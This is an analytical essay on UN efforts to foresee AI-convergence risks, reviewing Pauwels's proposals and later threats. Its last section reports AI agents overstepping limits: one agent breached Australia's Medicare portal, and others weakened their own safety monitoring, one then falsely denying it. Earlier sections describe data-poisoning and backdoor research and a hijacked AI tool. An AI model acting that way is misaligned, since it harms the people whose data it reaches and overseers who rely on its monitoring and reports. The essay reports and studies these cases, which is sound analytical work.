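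The *UN Global Risk Report* (2024) draws on a survey in which more than 1,100 people in 136 countries assessed 28 risks. AI and other frontier technologies ranked 17th in importance, but 42% of respondents expected serious harm from them between 2025 and 2031, a higher share than for any other risk in that period.

The survey also offers some support for Pauwels's diagnosis. Respondents scored how well multilateral institutions identify, reduce and mitigate each risk. For AI, institutions scored 4.2 on identification, against an average of 4.7 across all risks, but were close to average on reduction (4.0 against 4.1) and mitigation (4.1 in both cases). Respondents therefore thought institutions were worse at identifying AI risks than the average risk, which is the weakness that foresight should address. But these scores are perceptions, and many respondents may know little about how the institutions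 work.

The four scenarios in the risk report are called breakdown, status quo, progress and breakthrough, according to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*. They range from fragmented to strong cooperation between countries, so they are useful for arguing that countries should cooperate, but less useful for finding out what happens when two technologies interact. The report explores scenarios in a general way and gathers many opinions, though a survey is a weak form of involvement. Alongside the report, Guterres promised a team to deal with false information, procedures for responding to complex global shocks, and a second risk report by December 2026.

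Guterres later asked his disarmament advisers to consider how science and technology might affect security by 2045, the UN's centenary. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025) names Pauwels as one of eight outside experts who gave presentations. Her presentation does not show that the board adopted the 2019 report's proposal.

The board mapped eight fields, from AI and biotechnology to new materials, and considered how they might interact with existing weapons. It discussed data poisoning in military AI and the possible convergence of biological and chemical agents. The board's guiding principles fulfil the Observatory's third function, but only for disarmament. Officials from the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons bodies briefed the board, which is the kind of contact across institutions that Pauwels wanted. None of the eight outside experts came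 from a company, although the board warned that heavy private investment could worsen an arms race.

The General Assembly created the International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The IPI Global Observatory traces the idea to an advisory body that Guterres set up in 2023. The panel has 40 members, and Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority* reports that one co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel's task is to assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities every year, according to United Nations University's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. It issued a preliminary report in July 2026.

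An assessment of evidence would improve the Observatory's scenarios but can't replace them, because there is little evidence yet about attacks that nobody has tried. The panel also concentrates on AI, while Pauwels wanted to bring in different specialists for each combination of technologies. The Assembly left the job of bringing together a wider group to a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance. PRI, a network of investors, reports that the first dialogue attracted world leaders, civil society and business executives. The dialogue includes companies, which the disarmament exercise lacked, but a large conference is poorly suited to working through a scenario in detail.

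On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year". His call concerns norms and oversight, the other two jobs in Pauwels's 2018 essay, and includes none of the Observatory's functions. It is much more ambitious than her 2019 proposal. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

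### One body or several?

Several UN bodies now each do part of what Pauwels proposed. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of other international institutions to consider whether dividing the work in this way is a good arrangement. They cite Pauwels's report for the idea that a foresight capacity within the system could allow faster or even proactive responses, and add that a central organisation with real power could make better use of it.

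Their first argument for centralisation is that separate bodies can make conflicting rules. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of chemicals called HFCs, although these are potent greenhouse gases. Countries took decades to agree on an amendment to deal with the conflict. A central body can catch such contradictions sooner. It can also save money and make participation easier for poor countries and civil society groups, which can't afford to send experts to every meeting.

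One argument against a central body is that it could be slow to agree on rules. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while the round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. A central body is also a single target for lobbyists, and if it fails, it may block better attempts. Strict rules tend to drive countries away, while rules that everyone will accept tend to be weak. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could help but that a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching whether the existing bodies conflict, coordinate and fill gaps before deciding whether to create a central one.

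Most of these objections apply less to the Observatory, because Cihon and colleagues are mainly concerned with bodies that make rules. The Observatory's scenario writers wouldn't need 125 governments to agree on a text. The scientific panel produced its preliminary report within a year of its creation, which suggests an advisory body can move fairly quickly. Lobbying remains a problem, since the Observatory would invite companies to help describe the dangers of their own products. A single shared method could also lead everyone who uses it to miss the same risks.

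The best arrangement is probably a small central foresight team and several separate bodies that make rules. AI convergence crosses the boundaries between those bodies, so someone needs to look at the whole. If the team did poor work, the other bodies could ignore it with little harm done. Poor foresight could do considerably more harm if the same organisation also made the rules.

Neither arrangement removes the political resistance that Pauwels anticipated in her 2018 essay. She expected powerful states to protect their advantages and oppose a UN role, especially in military AI, and thought that large companies might see little value in multilateral rules for profitable technology. States with superior technology had already opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare. Her expectation about states soon proved right. Canada and France had proposed an International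 Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, but the United States vetoed it in 2019 at the G7, a group of rich democracies, and the negotiations moved to the OECD.

Cihon and colleagues suspect that the underlying problem may be geopolitical, in which case redesigning institutions won't solve it. The General Assembly has since managed to create an expert panel, probably in part because governments give up very little by agreeing to a panel that assesses evidence. Under Guterres's framework, they would have to accept independent oversight, and the countries with the most advanced AI have the most to lose from that.

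## How the threats have developed since 2019

Pauwels revised her account of the threats in a 2021 paper on biotechnology and a 2024 paper on information warfare. Since then, researchers have run new experiments, and there have been real cases involving criminals, armies and pranksters.

### Pauwels's revisions

In *Cyber-biosecurity*, Pauwels (2021) sorted attacks by their target, describing those on biomedical data, on automated drug production, and on the software that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences. She dropped the drones and the single chain of events from her 2019 scenario. The publisher was a centre in Helsinki that helps EU and NATO countries deal with hybrid threats, which are hostile acts that mix military and non-military methods.

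The attack on screening software was the main addition. Some companies that make DNA to order were developing AI to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do. Pauwels warned that an attacker could corrupt the shared data that trains this software, so that it misses real threats or its users stop trusting it. This is data poisoning in the narrow, machine-learning sense, which is mostly not how she used the term in 2019.

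She also exaggerated how far such attacks had progressed. She wrote that hacks had "already resulted in the manipulation of sensitive information", from cancer scans to genomes, but her examples were researchers' demonstrations. One was the hospital-scan study. In another, a Harvard team changed a few pixels in an image to fool software that diagnoses skin cancer. The only real attack she cited was a phishing campaign against organisations that kept COVID-19 vaccines cold, which IBM exposed in December 2020. The attackers wanted passwords, and phishing doesn't require AI. Pauwels suggested that they might have gone on to alter information about shipments, which is possible, but she gave no evidence that they did.

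Pauwels's remedies became more practical. She still asked for foresight, but she also wanted ways to authenticate data, so that a laboratory could tell whether anyone had changed its records.

Software that writes text and produces images and speech was in everyday use by the time a Canadian think tank published *Preparing for Next-Generation Information Warfare with Generative AI* (Pauwels, 2024) in December 2024. In Pauwels's 2019 argument, AI mostly analysed data and ran machines, but now it could also teach. A chatbot might coach an untrained person through a technical problem, a danger she called "the weaponization of dual-use knowledge itself". She had expected in 2017 that robots would replace the skill people acquire at the laboratory bench, and she now expected software to teach some of it.

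The paper describes a new scenario in which a hostile state fakes an epidemic during a long war. The state spreads false news reports and forged videos of doctors, and runs automated accounts that argue with anyone who doubts the story. Then it releases a real but non-lethal agent and plants false samples so that tests seem to confirm the epidemic. Frightened people crowd the hospitals, and the target country's allies become discouraged.

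Unlike the 2019 scenario, in which the false warnings came last and exploited a real contamination, this one begins with false reports, and the biology only makes them more convincing. It is a better scenario for planners because the false reports could do harm even if the attackers never managed the laboratory work.

Some of the paper's best evidence comes from Ukraine. Pro-Russian operatives joined local chat groups and ran channels aimed at single communities. While Russian forces were attacking those areas, the operatives posted false claims that officials had fled and misleading information about evacuation routes. The effects could be deadly, but the operations Pauwels describes didn't require generative AI and could be carried out by people with a phone and knowledge of the area.

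Pauwels also turned from foresight to law. The laws of war permit some deception, such as misleading an enemy army about where an attack will come, but forbid encouraging unlawful violence. A false evacuation route is harder to classify, and she thinks lawyers urgently need to clarify the rules.

### Poisoned models and poisoned web pages

A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of documents needed to poison a language model hardly changed with the size of the model or its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to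 control some percentage of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison because they learn from more data. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, puts the number needed to mislead a model at fewer than 300 files.

If an attacker writes 300 documents of 1,000 tokens each, they make up 0.005% of the smallest training set and about 0.0001% of the largest. If the attacker needed 0.005% of the largest set too, that would take 13,000 documents. Getting 300 pages onto the web is easy by comparison, but the attacker still has to get them past any filters the developer uses.

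The attack planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. Here, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers thought this example unlikely to pose significant risks in the most advanced models. A backdoor that made a model give subtly wrong advice about medicines would be much worse, and the gibberish test doesn't establish how many documents it would take to plant one.

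Other experiments come closer to this. *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, describes a 2025 experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer in Manchester, spent about an hour and less than $100 poisoning an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. An attacker would then have to persuade people to use the altered copy.

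Documented attacks and pranks have mostly been cruder. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a reporter who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. That was probably too fast for them to have learned it in training, so they likely found the page through a web search. A Reddit group with 46,000 followers tries to mislead AI systems. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), such groups once caused DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that President Donald Trump had died of rabies.

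A more serious case came in May 2026, when security researchers found that the most popular new model package on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, contained software that stole information. Vectra AI counts this as a form of poisoning, but the attackers used the model only as bait and did not need to corrupt anything it had learned.

Data poisoning may also be an organised business. An OECD incident entry, *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), describes a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in Chinese models. But the OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says the database doesn't represent its official views, so the entry is weak evidence of how large the trade is.

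Defenders therefore have to protect more than training data. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists as weak points Wikipedia, data labelers, and the systems that fetch documents for a model. Showing a chatbot a false page poisons data only in Pauwels's broad sense, because the model isn't trained on that page. So far, this has been easier than poisoning training data.

### More flaws, and a hijacked tool

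By mid-November 2026, security researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025". The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If the number of recorded flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share, the number they exploit doubles too. At 1.4%, that is about 1,400 flaws out of 100,000, compared with 700 out of 50,000. The share for 2026 may also rise, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. But the surge is partly a sign that defenders are looking harder. Many of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and a maintainer can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported.

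Criminals have also used AI to do work that would once have required several skilled people. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a SIPRI study by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), describes a case that Anthropic disclosed that August. Criminals used Anthropic's coding tool to choose which data to steal from their victims, decide how much ransom to demand, and write the threats.

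In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's "FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft" (November 2026). A Futurism report that month on Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool that belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's "Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says" (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that hijacking Binance's tool was the only new element, and that the attackers could have done everything else without AI.

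In most of Pauwels's scenarios, the attacker supplies the AI. If Segal is right, the theft supports a different worry, that a company that gives an AI tool access to its systems also gives that access to anyone who can take control of the tool. Better AI for defenders doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, since a more useful tool usually needs more access.

### Biology

The greatest imagined harms are in biology, where the evidence of actual harm is weakest. In the most cited demonstration, researchers made an AI program for finding medicines search for toxic molecules instead. It proposed 40,000 in under six hours, according to *A Critical Juncture*, a policy memo on weapons of mass destruction (Vestergaard, 2025). These were only computer designs, and turning one into a weapon would take much more work.

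How far there is to go is disputed. In *Governing the AI–biotech convergence*, Trump, Cummings and colleagues (2026) draw on a US National Academies assessment that found AI's abilities in this field remained limited. Good data is scarce, living things are complicated, and someone still has to test each design in a laboratory. Trump and colleagues describe the risk as real but "presently bounded by technical and data limitations", and want governments to act before those limits weaken. AI has improved a great deal since their article appeared in January 2026, which matters more for the limits on design than for the need to do experiments.

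Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, distinguish chatbots, which make existing knowledge easier to use, from specialised design tools, which can extend what is possible. Chatbots mainly help novices, while design tools are more useful to people who already have skill and equipment, so screening a chatbot's answers does little to stop an expert who uses a design tool.

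Pauwels would want to know what happens when someone uses both tools. In the literature that Sabra and colleagues review, some researchers expect the combination to create risks that neither tool has alone, while others treat the two as largely separate problems. The reviewers also find only moderate agreement about how close the field is to catastrophic misuse.

Experts disagree partly because they come from different fields. Boulanin and colleagues observe that AI researchers tend to worry that chatbots will lower the knowledge barrier, while biosecurity specialists point to everything else an attacker needs, including money, skill and a motive. Biological weapons were neither easy nor cheap for past state programmes to produce. The specialists are probably right that information alone isn't enough, but those programmes are a less reliable guide to a future in which software also helps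 solve the practical problems, a possibility Pauwels raised in 2024.

### Forgery and surveillance

Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a forged audio recording appeared online in which the leader of a pro-European party seemed to discuss buying votes. Parties were supposed to stay silent about the election at that point, which made the recording harder to rebut. The party leader denied that it was genuine, but it spread widely, and he lost the election.

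This is very close to the forged election video that Pauwels had imagined in 2018. In her 2024 paper, Pauwels wrote that the recording "likely contributed" to the result. Boulanin and colleagues are more careful, noting that researchers still debate its effect and that nobody has firmly established Russia's direct involvement in making it. Their reading is better because elections have many causes, and nobody can test how this one would have turned out without the recording.

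Fraud is easier to count. Vestergaard cites figures from the identity company Entrust showing that digital forgeries rose by 244% in a year and outnumbered physical counterfeits by 2024. Deepfakes, which are convincing AI forgeries of a person's face or voice, made up 40% of biometric fraud, which tries to defeat checks such as face scans. Entrust sells protection against fraud, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. Growth rates can also mislead. Attacks involving deepfakes rose by 3,000% in 2023, but about 80% of fraud attacks that year were less sophisticated.

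Simple deception remains common in war as well. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas, an AI-generated picture of a baby crying in the rubble went viral, but people also passed off real photographs from earlier wars and disasters as new.

Pauwels's most disturbing example of surveillance dates from 2013, when the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported Bashar al-Assad, took the contact details of millions of people from a messaging service and gave them to the government. Its members also posed as other people to trick activists into revealing dissidents' names and meeting places. A 2021 report by a law-school clinic and the campaign group Access Now said investigators suspected the hacking had guided deadly attacks.

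AI could speed up such work by helping a security service that has stolen millions of contacts decide whom to pursue. Pauwels adds that generative AI could use the same personal details to write propaganda for each recipient or to pose as a friend in conversation. These are reasonable extensions of what the Syrian hackers did by hand, but she presents them as possibilities. The case itself mostly shows how much harm a government can do with stolen contact lists.

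### Have attackers combined the technologies?

AI is already combined with one other technology in many harmful uses, most clearly in commercial drones. Some of these drones can navigate by themselves and follow people or objects. Armies have used drones from the Chinese company DJI on a massive scale in Ukraine, although DJI says it opposes this. This use of drones is AI convergence in Pauwels's sense, and it has done far more damage than any poisoned AI model.

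Attackers have also combined methods. The Binance thieves deceived people and hijacked software, and Russian forces timed false messages to coincide with attacks on the ground. But these cases don't resemble the 2019 scenario, and none involves an engineered organism.

The likely reason is that each extra technology requires different skills. Thieves who can get $6.3 billion by deceiving staff and taking over a tool don't need a laboratory. A long chain of technologies makes more sense for a state that wants to cause panic, and a state may also be better at hiding its involvement.

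Experts' fears roughly match this record. Boulanin and colleagues asked a small group from government, universities, industry and civil society to rate their concern about the misuse of AI from 0 to 5. They also asked whether generative AI had significantly changed the situation by introducing new threats. The averages below are calculated from the individual scores.

| Misuse of AI for | Average concern | Gave the top score | Called generative AI game-changing |
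|---|---|---|---|
| Political purposes, such as surveillance and deception | 4.9 | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 4.4 | 9 of 15 | 9 of 14 |
| Physical attacks | 3.7 | 1 of 14 | 3 of 11 |

The ranking supports Pauwels's emphasis on deception and trust. The experts were also concerned about physical attacks, which nine of the 14 gave a score of 4, but they were less inclined to think that generative AI had created new ones. The group is too small for fine comparisons, and Boulanin and colleagues warn that experts judge risks partly by how familiar they are with the field. They published the results in November 2025, before the surge in recorded flaws and the Binance theft, so a new survey might well rank cyberattacks higher.

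### Breaches nobody ordered

The SIPRI survey covered deliberate misuse, which also dominates Pauwels's scenarios. A human attacker is behind every step of the attack in her World Economic Forum essay. The public summaries of the 2019 report, including the long one by Think UN, don't mention AI systems breaking into anything without being told to. Her idea of "atomized responsibility", from the United Nations essay, comes closest to this possibility, but the responsibility it describes belongs only to people making choices. In 2024 she expected generative AI to become more autonomous and its consequences harder to control, but in her scenario of a faked epidemic, a government still gave the orders.

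In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps and chooses each step itself. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

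By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents". On 20 October, the company described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026).

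Few people had expected this so soon. In July 2025 Vestergaard wrote that AI agents able to set and pursue their own goals "may be a decade away", although she noted that simpler agents were already automating complex work. Boulanin and colleagues had a category for unintended harm, which they call accidental risk, but their main example of AI escaping human control was a superintelligent system, a scenario they described as hypothetical and highly contested. The Medicare breach was much more ordinary, because an agent can enter a system it should have left alone without being cleverer than people.

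A health database is the kind of target Pauwels wanted governments to protect. Good access controls on a portal should stop an AI agent as well as a thief. But the threat of punishment won't deter an agent that was never meant to attack, and investigators who look for an enemy with a motive won't find one. Australia needed prompt notice from the company that ran the agent, but waited about three months for it.
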